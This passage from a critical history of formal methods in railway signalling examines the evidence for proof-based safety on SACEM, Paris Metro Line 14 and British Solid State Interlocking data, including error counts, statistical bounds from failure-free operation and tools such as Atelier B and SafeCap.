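Formal work took up slightly more than half of the validation effort, and according to Lugand it saved nothing on testing. Accounts differ on whether it was expensive. GEC Alsthom and RATP staff said in the survey that they believed the overall cost had not risen, though they had no figures. Dollé, whose employer later took over Matra Transport, calls the exercise very costly for RATP. The cost could have been a problem for RATP without being one for the supplier.

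### What the engineers found

The published error counts cannot be added together because they cover different things. Craigen and colleagues report 15 to 20 "differences" found while the team was writing the new specification. Dollé reports about twenty design errors. RATP's staff count only dangerous faults. Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, lists ten unsafe bugs that the test-based process had missed, and Blanc and Ordioni mention more than ten unsafe scenarios, all corrected before trains carried passengers in 1989. The figures would be consistent if about half of some twenty errors were dangerous, but none of these writers confirms this. They also do not describe any of the errors, so an outsider cannot judge how likely any of them was to cause an accident.

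The order of events matters for RATP's claim that proof caught what tests had missed. According to Bonvoisin, validation had finished when tests on the line revealed unsafe behaviour. This prompted a first attempt at formal proof, led by experts without tools, who fixed dangerous bugs that the test campaigns had not found. But GEC Alsthom's engineers said they had adopted Hoare's method at the start, in 1982, and they did have a tool for it.

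Both versions could be right if Bonvoisin means the later work in B. The timing fits, since RATP spent some 18 months examining the system after the supplier finished testing in March 1986. Blanc and Ordioni also describe a decision to model existing code because of concern about its safety, with help from Jean-Raymond Abrial and another expert, Stéphane Natkin. In that case, both the tests and the assertion proofs had missed the dangerous bugs, and a better specification was needed to expose them. Alternatively, RATP's staff may have merged two stages of work into one story. Lugand did credit Hoare's method with finding bugs, some of them critical to safety, while calling it very cumbersome.

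Under either version, testing deserves some of the credit. In Bonvoisin's account, the warning came from tests on the line. RATP's team also found many anomalies in the specification by running 600 operating scenarios it had devised. Most of the anomalies were in degraded modes, the ways a system behaves when part of it has failed.

### How much credit proof deserves

SACEM was the first safety-critical software on French railways, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had shown no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. The record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that proof works.

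One reason is that a fault in train protection can stay hidden. The forgotten margin in the example does no harm until a driver exceeds the limit by one or two kilometres per hour, and even then the train will probably arrive safely. A system with "no unsafe behaviour detected" may therefore still contain faults that nobody had occasion to notice.

Twenty-six years is also short by the standards of safety engineering. Blanc and Ordioni say that trains on line A run 40,000 km a day. If SACEM had supervised every kilometre, and trains averaged 40 km/h, 26 years would come to about 9.5 million train-hours. If no failures occur in that time, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 divided by the number of hours, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That bound is some 300 times the theoretical rate of 10⁻⁹ for the processor and its transmission. SACEM supervises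 only part of the line, so the real record supports an even looser bound. Dehbonei and Mejia made a related point about testing in 1994, citing research that had found measuring the reliability of ultra-reliable software almost infeasible.

SACEM's good record also had several possible causes. The coded processor stopped the train when the hardware malfunctioned. Separate teams handled design, implementation and safety, and engineers studied possible failures with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A ten-person committee, set up because France had never approved anything like SACEM, reviewed the result. RATP had no comparable system developed without proof, so nobody can separate the effect of proof from that of the other precautions.

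The errors found before service are better evidence. Formal work revealed about ten dangerous faults that remained in the software after a thorough test campaign. More testing might have found some of them, but exhaustive testing was impossible. Which part of the formal work revealed the faults is less clear. Ten people spent months rewriting the requirements of an existing program, with help from some of the best specialists in France, and any review on that scale would have found mistakes. The notation probably helped by forcing the reviewers to be exact, and the survey's interviewees said that the formality of the specification helped them keep it coherent. The 15 to 20 differences came from writing the specification and comparing it by hand, so they are evidence for precise specification at least as much as for proof.

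GEC Alsthom concluded that it should use B from the beginning next time, and almost immediately did so on smaller projects. For the Calcutta metro, it specified, refined and proved a train protection program of about 3,000 lines, and a prototype was running there by March 1992. A larger system for SNCF had about 19,000 lines of Ada code. Dehbonei and Mejia list it among the applications "fully" developed in B, although their company had told Craigen and colleagues two years earlier that it had sacrificed part of the proof to meet deadlines. Dollé calls Line 14, which opened in 1998, the first industrial use of the B method. The Calcutta program has a better claim to being first, but it never became a showcase.

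## What Paris Metro Line 14 showed

SACEM's engineers wrote their software first and proved it afterwards. For Line 14, the first driverless metro in Paris, RATP wanted the software to be proved as it was written. It gave the contract for the control system, Météor, to Matra Transport International, which Siemens later took over. According to Bonvoisin, in 1995 RATP required Matra to develop the train protection software with the B method. The line opened on 15 October 1998. It had seven stations, 7.2 km of track and 19 trains at opening, according to *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a talk by the head of RATP's safety software workshop.

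RATP made the task harder by asking for a line where ordinary trains with drivers could run among the automatic ones. An ordinary train could not report its position to the system, and its driver could ignore a signal. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, explain how the software kept the trains apart. It divided the track into short "virtual blocks". In every program cycle, a trackside computer worked out which blocks a train occupied or might occupy. It used track sensors, optical barriers, position messages from the equipped trains and its result from the previous cycle. It then gave each automatic train a target point that the train must not pass.

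### From a sentence to a program

Matra began with a functional specification of the whole system, which its engineers divided among the computers on the trains and beside the track. They wrote a software requirements document for each type of computer, expressed the requirements as an abstract model in B, and refined that model into a concrete one. A tool then translated the concrete model into the programming language Ada.

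Dollé illustrates the steps with a rule that is small enough to check by hand: a train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. The abstract model treats the train and the zone as sets of positions along the track:

train ∩ zone ≠ ∅ ⇔ brake = on

The symbol ∩ stands for the positions that the two sets share, ∅ is the empty set, and ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The brake must therefore be on exactly when the train and the zone overlap. The formula does not specify how a computer should check for this overlap.

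In the concrete model, the engineer replaces the sets with numbers. The train stretches from *a* at the rear to *b* at the front, and the zone from *c* to *d*. The program checks the following list in order and applies the first line whose condition holds.

| Line | Condition | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c > d (there is no zone) | off |
| 2 | b ≤ c | off |
| 3 | a ≤ c and b ≥ c | on |
| 4 | a ≥ c and b ≤ d | on |
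| 5 | a ≤ c and b ≥ d | on |
| 6 | a ≤ d and b ≥ d | on |
| 7 | a > d | off |

This gives eight proof obligations, one for each line and one for the case where no condition holds. Line 7 is easy. If the rear of the train is past the end of the zone, the train cannot overlap it, so the brake should be off.

Dollé leaves line 2 as an exercise for the reader, but it can't be completed. Suppose the zone runs from 100 to 200 metres and the train from 60 to 100. They share the position 100, so the abstract model requires the brake, but line 2 leaves it off. Changing ≤ to < in line 2 fixes this, because line 3 then covers a train whose front is exactly at the start of the zone. Dollé may have made the error deliberately or by accident. It is a good example of what proof can find, since a tester would notice it only by placing the front of the train at exactly that point.

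Line 4 assumes, without stating it, that *a* ≤ *b*. If *a* were greater than *b*, the train would cover no positions, yet line 4 could still apply the brake. The engineer therefore has to add this condition to the model and prove that every operation that moves the train preserves it. B users call such a permanent condition an invariant.

Proof covers only one of the steps between the written requirements and a moving train. Dollé describes how Siemens checked each step in 2007:

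| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Written requirements to abstract model | People reread the model against the text and ran functional tests |
| Abstract model to concrete model | Proof |
| Concrete model to Ada | Two independent translation tools |
| Ada to the running program | The coded processor, while the train ran |

Siemens derived its functional tests from the written requirements, not the formal model, so that a mistake in the model would not carry over into the tests. It did not test individual units of code because the proofs had already covered them. Matra had taken the same approach on Line 14. According to Boulanger and Gallardo, functional tests there replaced the usual three levels of testing.

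B has no direct way to express time, but engineers can write timing rules by assuming that the program runs at constant intervals, which they rely on the hardware to ensure.

The hardest step to check is the one from the written requirements to the abstract model. Thierry Lecomte, who works for CLEARSY, the seller of Atelier B, writes in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2009) that a requirement of two or three lines can turn into a full page of mathematics. Only specialists can compare the two, and they make mistakes. He mentions an automatic pilot for a metro that could not stop a train at a platform because of an error in the specification. Dollé's rule has a gap of this kind, because it applies the brake only once the train has reached the zone. If the zone is there to protect a stationary train, the rule acts too late, and a correct proof would not reveal that.

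### The proofs and the people behind them

The safety software for Line 14 consisted of 1,150 B components with about 115,000 lines of B, from which a tool generated 86,000 lines of Ada. The B code produced 27,800 proof obligations, and Matra proved all of them. In a 1999 conference paper, Matra's engineers reported that the theorem prover, which they had customised for the project, proved 92% of the obligations automatically. People had to guide it through the other 2,254.

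Published estimates of how long the interactive proofs took are less reliable than they look. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré 2014), a message to a system safety mailing list, gives 7.1 person-months for Line 14 and 4.6 for the Roissy shuttle. Both work out at almost exactly 315 proofs per person-month, or 15 per working day. Someone probably calculated both totals by assuming that pace, without timing the engineers. If so, the matching pace is no evidence about whether engineers had become faster by the time of the Roissy project.

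The totals also leave out most of the work. On the Canarsie line, according to Mentré, writing the requirements in formal notation took 28 person-months, while refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took nine each. Engineers spent about three times as long stating what the software should do as they spent on proofs that needed human guidance.

Line 14 needed far more preparation than an ordinary project could manage. Matra's engineers described a four-year programme to make the method and its tools usable at this scale, and a team of B experts who supported the developers. RATP paid to turn GEC Alsthom's in-house tool into Atelier B. Lecomte puts the cost at several million euros and says that one man decided to fund the first prototype.

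RATP also had to satisfy itself that the theorem prover was sound. A prover works by applying mathematical rules, and a single false rule could allow it to "prove" something untrue. Lecomte describes four precautions:

- Outside experts examined the prover.
- A second prover, built for the purpose, checked most of its rules.
- A committee proved by hand the rules that the second prover could not handle.
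- A third, very small prover checked the second.

By Lecomte's account, RATP ended up with about as many people checking the process and its documents as the supplier had writing the software.

Pelhate nevertheless told his audience that software developed in B cost about the same as conventional software and was of higher quality. He said Matra now used B on all its projects, even for some software with no safety role. A supplier would probably not do that if the method were prohibitively expensive. But Pelhate gave no figures, and if his comparison left out what RATP had spent on tools and checking, it made B look cheaper than it was.

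### No bug found

The best-known result from Line 14 is that nobody found a bug in the software after the proofs were complete. Matra's engineers reported in 1999 that functional validation, integration, tests on the line and the first months of service had revealed none. CLEARSY quotes Claude Hennebert, a senior RATP official, as saying in April 1998, six months before the line opened, that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

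The 1999 result has several weaknesses as evidence. The people who reported it worked for the supplier, and the line had been carrying passengers for less than a year. Matra had also, understandably, kept no count of the errors that the proofs exposed, since an engineer who cannot prove an obligation corrects the model and tries again without filing a bug report. Finding no errors afterwards would be strong evidence of the power of proof if it had removed several hundred, but if it had removed only a handful, most of the credit would belong to the people who wrote the models.

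Matra's engineers compared Line 14 with an earlier, less complex project that the company had developed conventionally. The difference in complexity counts in B's favour, since the more complex project should have produced more errors. But Matra had more experience by the time of Line 14, and it also had expert support and a customer that checked everything.

### RATP's own count of errors

As its policy required, RATP validated Matra's safety software a second time, using methods different from Matra's. Boulanger and Gallardo's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* describes how a team at RATP read the specifications, listed the safety properties that each function had to satisfy and built 23 models of the functions. One such property, given in Boulanger's later slide presentation of the same title, is that only an equipped train in automatic mode, whose position the system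 knows, may have a target.

The team used the models to choose tests and predict the correct result of each one. It then ran more than 5,000 tests on the real equipment, connected to a simulator. In total, it made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. Boulanger and Gallardo add that the safety-critical anomalies were all corrected before the latest version came out.

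There are at least three ways to reconcile the figures of 110 anomalies and no bugs, but Boulanger and Gallardo do not give enough detail to choose between them.

An anomaly may have been in code that Matra wrote without B. The count covers the safety-critical software "as a whole", which could include the routines that connect the proved functions to the hardware.

It may also have come from the specification. If the requirements set a safety margin too small, Matra's engineers could have carried it faithfully through the model into the code. Matra would not count this as a bug, because the code met its specification, but RATP's testers would, because the train stopped too late.

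The last possibility is that some anomalies were in versions of the software that Matra had not finished proving. RATP's team worked in parallel with the development, and its count covers three versions.

The "no bug" claim still holds in the narrow sense that, as far as anyone has reported, the finished code never departed from its formal specification. The broader claim that validation found nothing wrong with the safety software does not hold. RATP's figures also suggest that more of the problems were in the specifications than in the software. The team made almost four times as many criticisms of the specifications as it found anomalies in the software, although a criticism may be a request for clearer wording rather than a report of an error.

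The proofs also relied on stated assumptions about the configuration data, and the data had errors too. RATP's team worked backwards from the data that Matra's tool had generated to reconstruct the original description of the line, then compared the two. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this step alone revealed "a great many errors".

### How the claim grew

Pelhate, a manager who knew the project well, gave a talk about it in 2001, three years after the line opened. He reported the number of lines of code and proofs, and claimed only a "high level of quality" for the software. Stronger wording came later, mostly from companies with a commercial interest.

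Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, repeated the 1999 result, extended it to nine years of service and added that the software was still in version 1.0. His 2009 paper has the same passage with the year changed. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), a sequel to the 2009 paper, repeats that nobody detected a bug but omits the version number. All three papers repeat one claim, and none mentions RATP's 110 anomalies. The version number does not necessarily conflict with the three versions that RATP's team examined, because Matra may have started numbering at the final release.

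Others extended the claim to more software. Dollé wrote in 2007 that since Line 14 opened, nobody had observed an anomaly in any of the software Siemens had developed this way. Lecomte wrote the same year that nobody had detected a bug so far. CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) makes a stronger claim, advertising "bug-free generated software for more than 20 years of operation". Nobody could know from experience that the software had no bugs.

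The reported amount of proved code grew as well. Bonvoisin's 2016 slides attribute 150,000 lines of Ada to the B method. Boulanger and Gallardo give the same number, but for code and data combined. Pelhate and Lecomte both put the code generated from B at 86,000 lines, so the slides overstate it by about three-quarters.

In his more careful written account, Bonvoisin says that the software "has never needed any modification" since it entered passenger service in 1998. This is consistent with the 110 anomalies, because RATP reported that they were found during development. It also differs slightly from Matra's claim, because an operator can decide that software with a minor fault does not need changing, and either live with the fault or work around it with an operating rule.

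The line changed several times while the program reportedly stayed the same. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* lists extensions north to Saint-Lazare in 2003 and south to Olympiades in 2007. A further extension took the line to Saint-Ouen. "Never modified" applies only to the general program, because the data that RATP had found hard to get right had to change with every extension.

The original software is no longer in use. In 2018, RATP ordered a replacement from Siemens for the existing line's 35 trains and, eventually, a fleet of 72. The new system carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024, so Météor had run for a little over 25 years. Siemens Mobility (2024) attributes the change to the need for more capacity and to extensions that doubled the line to 28 km, and mentions no fault in the old software.

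On 26 June 2024, four months after the new system entered service, CLEARSY announced that the software originally developed with B "continues to guarantee the safety and reliability" of the line. CLEARSY may have meant the new system, which has some connection to the original. Dollé had described an earlier version of the new product, Trainguard MT CBTC, as developed in B, and Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, reports that Siemens adapted the Line 14 product for many other metros. But the new system has its own code, and its record on Line 14 began in 2024. Bonvoisin's statement about the original system covers the 18 years up to 2016. For its remaining seven years, the only evidence is CLEARSY's publicity.

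### What zero failures can establish

If the software never failed dangerously between 1998 and its retirement, then, as with SACEM, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous failures is about 3 divided by its operating hours.

If a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is

e^(−rT)

Engineers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

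e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 / T

With a rate any higher than this, there would have been a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

If Line 14 had 50 trains, each running 7,000 hours a year for 26 years, the total would be 50 × 7,000 × 26 = 9.1 million train-hours. The bound would then be 3 ÷ 9.1 million, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. That is about 33 times the limit for a SIL 4 safety function, which is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

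These assumptions are generous. The line opened with 19 trains, and if it had kept that number throughout, the bound would be nearly 90 times the limit.

This figure is only an upper bound, and the true rate may well have been zero. But a fairly bad program could have produced the same record as a perfect one. Software with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times what SIL 4 permits, would fail 0.91 times on average over 9.1 million hours. A railway would therefore have a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%, of running it for a generation without seeing a failure.

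Waiting longer would not help much. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁸, the trains would have to run for 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 50 about 860 years.

Combining many lines would accumulate operating hours much faster, so Dollé's broad claim about all of Siemens's B software is more interesting than the claim about Line 14 alone. Siemens Mobility counts 4,351 trains equipped with its CBTC products. At 7,000 hours a year each, they would accumulate 300 million hours in about ten years. However, the calculation works only if the trains run the same software in similar conditions and someone reliably reports every failure. Siemens's trains run several products and versions, each line has its own data, and Dollé offered a single sentence without a list of systems, operating hours or incidents. If Siemens or its customers published such a list, it would be far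 more informative than another year of Line 14's record.

The formula also counts every hour as a new test. Metro trains make the same journeys every day, so this overstates the strength of the metro's record.

### Why a proof is different evidence

Dollé's small program shows why proof is not limited by the same shortage of hours. If positions are measured in whole metres on a line 8,500 metres long, the four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* can take about 5 × 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer that tried a million of them every second would need 165 years. Eight short proofs cover them all, including the case where the train's front is exactly at the edge of the zone.

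ter Beek and colleagues describe the difference in *Formal Methods in Industry*. Testing draws a sample from everything a system might do, so it can reveal a fault or support an estimate of how often something happens, but it cannot establish that a fault is absent. An exhaustive proof gives a yes or no answer for every possible run. It makes no difference to the proof whether a situation occurs every morning or once in a thousand years.

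Proof removes mismatches between the abstract model and the concrete one. It does not reduce errors in the specification, the data or the assumptions about sensors, so nobody can convert 27,800 proofs into an hourly failure rate.

Years of operation provide evidence about those other errors, because running real trains tests the specification, the data and the sensors together, including any assumptions the engineers never wrote down. The 25 years on Line 14 make it unlikely that the software had a serious fault in ordinary running. The proofs cover rare combinations of conditions that never occurred in ordinary running, provided that the specification handled them correctly.

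Conventionally developed SIL 4 software has the same statistical problem. Its operators cannot wait 860 years either, so they must rely on how the supplier built and tested it. Line 14 compares well with such software because RATP had a proof as well as thousands of tests and an independent review, while most operators would have had only the tests and the review.

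## Solid State Interlocking data from research to use

Matra's proofs for Line 14 covered the general program, but the configuration data needed separate checks. In British Rail's Solid State Interlocking (SSI), the data contains most of the rules that keep trains apart at a particular place, so researchers concentrated on verifying the data. British Rail developed SSI in the 1980s with the suppliers Westinghouse and GEC General Signal. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the predominant computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines. Railways in several other countries, including Australia, France and Belgium, also use it.

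Academics were publishing proofs about SSI data in the 1990s. The commercial projects that tool developers describe came more than twenty years later.

### One program and many sets of rules

*Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes how SSI works. Three identical processors run the same software and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the system disconnects it. The common program is only about 20 kilobytes. Its validators relied on structured analysis and extensive testing because proving machine code correct was intractable.

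The program repeats a cycle of 0.6 to 1 second, in which it reads the state of the points, signals and track detectors, applies the local rules and sends out commands. Signalling engineers write the local rules in the Geographic Data Language. Most rules have the form "if these conditions hold, take these actions", so preparing the data is a kind of programming.

The engineers worked from control tables, which list what must be true before each signal can clear. According to Morley, the tables were so hard to get right that some railways had given up using them as specifications. To check the data, people read it, ran simple tools that compared its syntax, and tested it heavily in the office and on site. People who read the data found errors haphazardly. Tests exposed logical flaws, but nobody could test every combination of trains, points and requests.

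### A route request with a condition missing

One of Morley's layouts has a track section, T7, that trains use in both directions. An eastbound train leaves signal 2, crosses sections T4, T6 and T7, and stops at signal 8. A westbound train leaves signal 9, crosses T9, T8 and T7, and stops at signal 5.

SSI keeps a separate record for each direction over each section. This record is called a sub-route, and it is either free or locked. When SSI sets a route, it locks the sub-routes along it, then frees them one at a time behind the train. Put into words, the rule for the eastbound route is:

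If
- points 2 and 3 are in the right position or free to move there,
- the westbound sub-route over T4 is free, and
- the westbound sub-route over T7 is free,

then set the route, command the points and lock the eastbound sub-routes over T4, T6 and T7.

Suppose the engineer leaves out the last condition. The safety property at stake is that SSI never locks both directions over T7 at once:

¬(east₇ ∧ west₇)

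Here *east₇* means that the eastbound sub-route is locked, and *west₇* means the same for the westbound one. A model checker starts with every sub-route free and tries the possible requests in every order. It needs only two to break the property:

| Event | Eastbound over T7 | Westbound over T7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | free | free |
| Signaller requests the route from signal 9 | free | locked |
| Signaller requests the route from signal 2 | locked | locked |

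With the condition in place, SSI would have discarded the second request.

Even with this mistake, the rules for clearing signals give some protection against a collision, because signal 2 normally stays red while signal 9 is green. But signal 9 returns to red once the westbound train has passed it. If that train has not yet reached T7, the track between signals 2 and 8 is still empty, so signal 2 can clear. Two trains are then heading for T7 from opposite ends. A tester who requested both routes without simulating a train would see signal 2 stay red and might well conclude that the data was safe.

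A theorem prover can find the mistake without searching through sequences of requests. Like RATP's PERF, it uses induction, in this case to check that each rule preserves the property. The full rule requires the westbound sub-route over T7 to be free and does not change it, so the property still holds. Without the last condition, the westbound sub-route might already be locked, so the proof fails and the engineer knows which rule to look at.

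The number of proofs grows with the number of rules, which is far smaller than the number of states. The drawback, as with PERF, is false alarms about states the system can never reach. Even the correct rule does not check the westbound sub-route over T6. The check is unnecessary because a westbound train crosses T6 before T4 and SSI frees the sub-routes in that order, so if T4 is free, T6 must be free too. A prover working on this rule alone lacks that fact, so it reports a conflict. Morley dealt with this by adding the missing fact to the properties the prover had to establish. Iliasov and colleagues explain that engineers left out such checks to save processing power, which was once scarce.

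### Prototypes and partial checks

Morley (1991), in *Modelling British Rail's Interlocking Logic*, had translated the data language into CCS, a process calculus for describing systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages. The report dealt with a simple signalling system and presented the translation as a first step towards showing that its data was safe. Morley did this work because signalling engineers needed a proof tool.

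For the 1996 thesis, Morley tried two methods on four small layouts. One program listed every state the interlocking could reach and checked each of them. The other used a general-purpose theorem prover, HOL, to check the data rule by rule. On the smallest layout, with three sets of points, listing the states took nine seconds and the proofs took over six minutes. On the largest, Thornton Junction, with six sets, listing the states took eight hours and the proofs 26 minutes. Morley estimated that Thornton Junction was about a third of the size of a real interlocking.

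The thesis then covers Leamington Spa, the first British scheme to use SSI, with 71 routes and 15 sets of points. The prover took three and a half hours to check the rules that free sub-routes behind trains, and it rejected two of them. One rejection happened because Morley had written down a property incorrectly. The other rule seemed to lack a condition, but Morley had no plan of the layout and could not tell whether the omission was deliberate. Without the plan, Morley also had to work out the safety properties from the data itself, so errors in the data could be copied into the properties. RATP had worried about the same risk with SACEM.

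Morley analysed only a handful of the rules for setting routes at Leamington Spa. The first took about nine hours, but adding a property later cut this to 28 minutes. The data was real, but the analysis came too late to play any role in approving the scheme.

Another part of the thesis revealed more serious problems. Neighbouring interlockings exchange messages to set a route that crosses the boundary between them. Morley found one flaw in this protocol while writing a model of it, and a second when the proof of the repaired model failed. Either flaw could cause an interlocking to release the far end of a route too early. Morley thought the delays needed to trigger the first were "hardly credible" and the second was possibly more dangerous, but advised against changing the common program unless signalling engineers judged the risk unacceptable. SSI had been in service for several years by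 then, so finding the flaws was a success for formal modelling, but it did not establish that any station's data was safe.

British Rail's own research on checking the data divided each layout into small areas to keep the number of states manageable. Outside the company, Simpson, Woodcock and Davies used another process calculus, CSP, in *The Mechanical Verification of Solid State Interlocking Geographic Data* (1997).

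Around 2001, researchers turned to NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker. One prototype read SSI data directly and checked five safety properties. Minkowitz reports in *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models* that the study covered only part of the data for one SSI application. The prototype's developers struggled to make the checker fast enough and concluded that a purpose-built tool would work better.

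*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) also used NuSMV on a single application, this time from Belgium. Its description of ordinary practice is more revealing than its experiment. Belgian railways had used SSI since 1992, and experts still wrote the data by hand. The expert who wrote the data also ran the safety tests, and the engineer in charge of the project reviewed it. An expert who misunderstood a rule when writing the data could easily repeat the mistake when testing it.

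Some papers make industrial use sound closer than it was. *Verification of solid state interlocking programs*, a 2014 paper by James, Lawrence and colleagues, opens by reporting "the inclusion of a formal method into an industrial design process". In the next sentence, they only "suggest" such a step, and they end the abstract by stating that the supplier, Invensys Rail, "is working to include" it. They did test their method on real interlockings, but the programs were in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles relay circuits, and not in the Geographic Data Language. Counting this paper by its title as a check of SSI data would therefore misstate both the language and the stage of adoption.

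Morley's work is less open to this complaint. The thesis mentions direct and indirect influence on the industry, but it calls the verifier a prototype and reports its running times and failures. Iliasov and colleagues concluded that academic studies of signalling verification "usually remain an academic exercise". A list of 1990s papers on SSI verification would therefore suggest an industrial practice that the papers do not describe.

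### Failures create a customer

The pressure for automatic checks came from the railway. Minkowitz, who works for Alstom, reports that errors in SSI-type data had caused unsafe failures on site. The root cause of every reported incident was a faulty condition for deciding when points were free to move. Some railway authorities were beginning to turn away from SSI-based products.

Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, then required its data suppliers to check for such errors automatically, and it asked industry and universities for solutions. Most proposals did not convince it. Some relied on automatic testing that did not cover enough of the data. Others used general theorem provers, which required specialist staff and translation into another notation, and seemed impractical for large interlockings.

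Alstom had taken over GEC General Signal, one of SSI's original developers, but according to Minkowitz it had no access to a definitive reference for the data language. It therefore wrote a formal specification of its own extended version in the VDM++ notation and built its tools from that.

To use the safety checker, an engineer describes an unsafe state in a notation similar to the data language, such as points 201 having just moved while a sub-route over them is locked. The tool searches back through the data for commands that could lead to that state and sets aside the rules that seem irrelevant. It then runs the remaining rules from a starting state, and from every new safe state they produce, until it finds a violation or runs out of states.

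For an area of medium complexity, the tool can check every set of points in a few minutes, but a single set can take several days if many routes over it cross into neighbouring interlockings. The tool found known errors in a demonstration, and Network Rail then hired Alstom to check data from existing installations. This industrial use was narrow because, apart from trials, the tool had checked only the conditions for moving points and some closely related rules for releasing routes. The tool also relies on setting aside some data to run quickly, and a bad rule for choosing which data to set aside could hide a real error.

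### SafeCap

SafeCap began as an academic platform at Newcastle University for studying railway capacity and safety. Computer scientists and signalling engineers then turned it into a dedicated checker for SSI data. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) describes SafeCap's aim as bringing formal verification into existing design work without a large initial investment.

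Engineers give SafeCap the data in its usual form and a plan of the layout. The tool turns the data into a list of possible state changes and tries to prove that each change preserves each safety property, using the same kind of reasoning as Morley's rule-by-rule proofs. One property is that the interlocking never commands points to a new position unless the track over them is clear. Another is that setting a route locks all its sub-routes. When a proof fails, SafeCap reports the problem and shows the relevant lines of data and part of the plan.

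By 2022 SafeCap was checking 55 properties taken from signalling standards. Checking them does not prove that trains cannot collide. Iliasov and colleagues call proving that strictly "almost hopeless", because drivers sometimes pass red signals and some operations deliberately bring two trains together.

They report that the team used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings in about two years, six as trials and 20 as commercial jobs on live signalling projects. The team's three most recently completed projects appear below alongside Morley's two largest layouts.

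| Layout | Routes | Sets of points | What the tool checked | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton Junction, 1996 | 16 | 6 | Route-setting and release rules | 26 minutes |
| Leamington Spa, 1996 | 71 | 15 | Release rules only | 3.5 hours |
| SafeCap project Y | 64 | 29 | 55 properties | 3 seconds |
| SafeCap project X | 140 | 48 | 55 properties | 37 seconds |
| SafeCap project Z | 190 | 64 | 55 properties | 4 minutes 25 seconds |

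Checking a set of data takes more than computing time. According to SYSTRA's *SafeCap*, a page from the engineering company that helped develop the tool, the whole check takes a couple of days, including setup and a commentary on the results. Most British layouts are available only as PDF images or drawing files, so someone has to convert them into a form the tool can use. A formal methods expert may have to adjust the proof methods, and a signalling engineer has to interpret the findings.

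The trials used data that was not in service. SafeCap found errors that people had planted, errors they already knew about and some they did not. SYSTRA reports that some of these would have let points move under trains. Iliasov and colleagues sort the findings from all 26 interlockings into four kinds:

- errors that engineers had to correct;
- vulnerabilities, where the data was safe only because of rules elsewhere that someone might later change;
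- deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train approach another to couple to it;
- false alarms.

They do not say how many findings were of each kind. This matters because a tool that found a dangerous error in every commercial project would be far more valuable than one that found mostly deliberate exceptions.

They report that the prover fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the statements that are true and provable, which is one source of false alarms. A typical interlocking has about 10,000 state changes and 50 properties, which makes 500,000 statements, so this rate would still allow up to 50 false alarms. Several could have the same cause, and an engineer could then dismiss them together. In 2019, Taylor and colleagues had written that they had eliminated every false alarm seen so far. The later paper is more cautious, probably because the team had by then seen a wider range of data.

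An industry group led by Network Rail has approved SafeCap for British signalling projects, but in the 2022 account engineers used its results only as advice and still carried out all the usual manual checks and tests. The team was preparing a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, so that suppliers could drop some of that work. The case has to address the possibility that SafeCap misreads the data and misses an error, which is less pressing while engineers still check everything themselves. The 2022 account does not cover 2025 or 2026. If suppliers have since allowed SafeCap to replace manual tests, that would be stronger evidence of trust than a longer list of projects.

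### Why it took so long

The SafeCap team blames cost, unfamiliar notation and the inability of earlier tools to handle large layouts. Taylor and colleagues argue that a company would have had to train its engineers, rewrite its signalling principles and buy specialist software, then wait years for a return. The team is selling a tool that avoids those problems, so it has an interest in this explanation. But Minkowitz, who works for a rival supplier, gives similar reasons why Network Rail rejected most of the early proposals.

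Methods that searched through all the states failed because there were too many. Leamington Spa could have up to 2²³⁰ in Morley's model, more than any computer could list. Scale explains less after 1996, because Morley had shown by then that rule-by-rule proof avoided the search. Later developers still had to make the proofs fast, and better hardware helped. Project Z used 67 gigabytes of memory at its peak, about 500 times the memory of the workstation on which Morley checked the message protocol.

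The data language was also an obstacle. Morley describes more successful work in the 1990s for Swedish railways, whose interlocking programs were systems of simple logical equations. The Geographic Data Language was much more complex and had no mathematical definition until researchers wrote one. Some of its difficult features still slow the tools down. A signal may have a choice of overlaps, the stretches of track kept clear beyond it in case a train fails to stop, and the interlocking may switch between them after it has set a route. Some of Morley's proofs failed because of these "swinging overlaps", and Iliasov and colleagues found that they are often why one interlocking takes much longer to check than another.

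Fitting the tools into engineers' work took longer than finding a suitable proof method. Morley expected signalling companies to acquire more computing skills and thought the medium-term prospects for formal methods "quite promising". Alstom and the SafeCap team instead built tools that read engineers' existing data and hid most or all of the mathematics. Many of the steps they added, such as importing plans and producing readable reports, have little to do with logic and would have been hard to publish as computer science.

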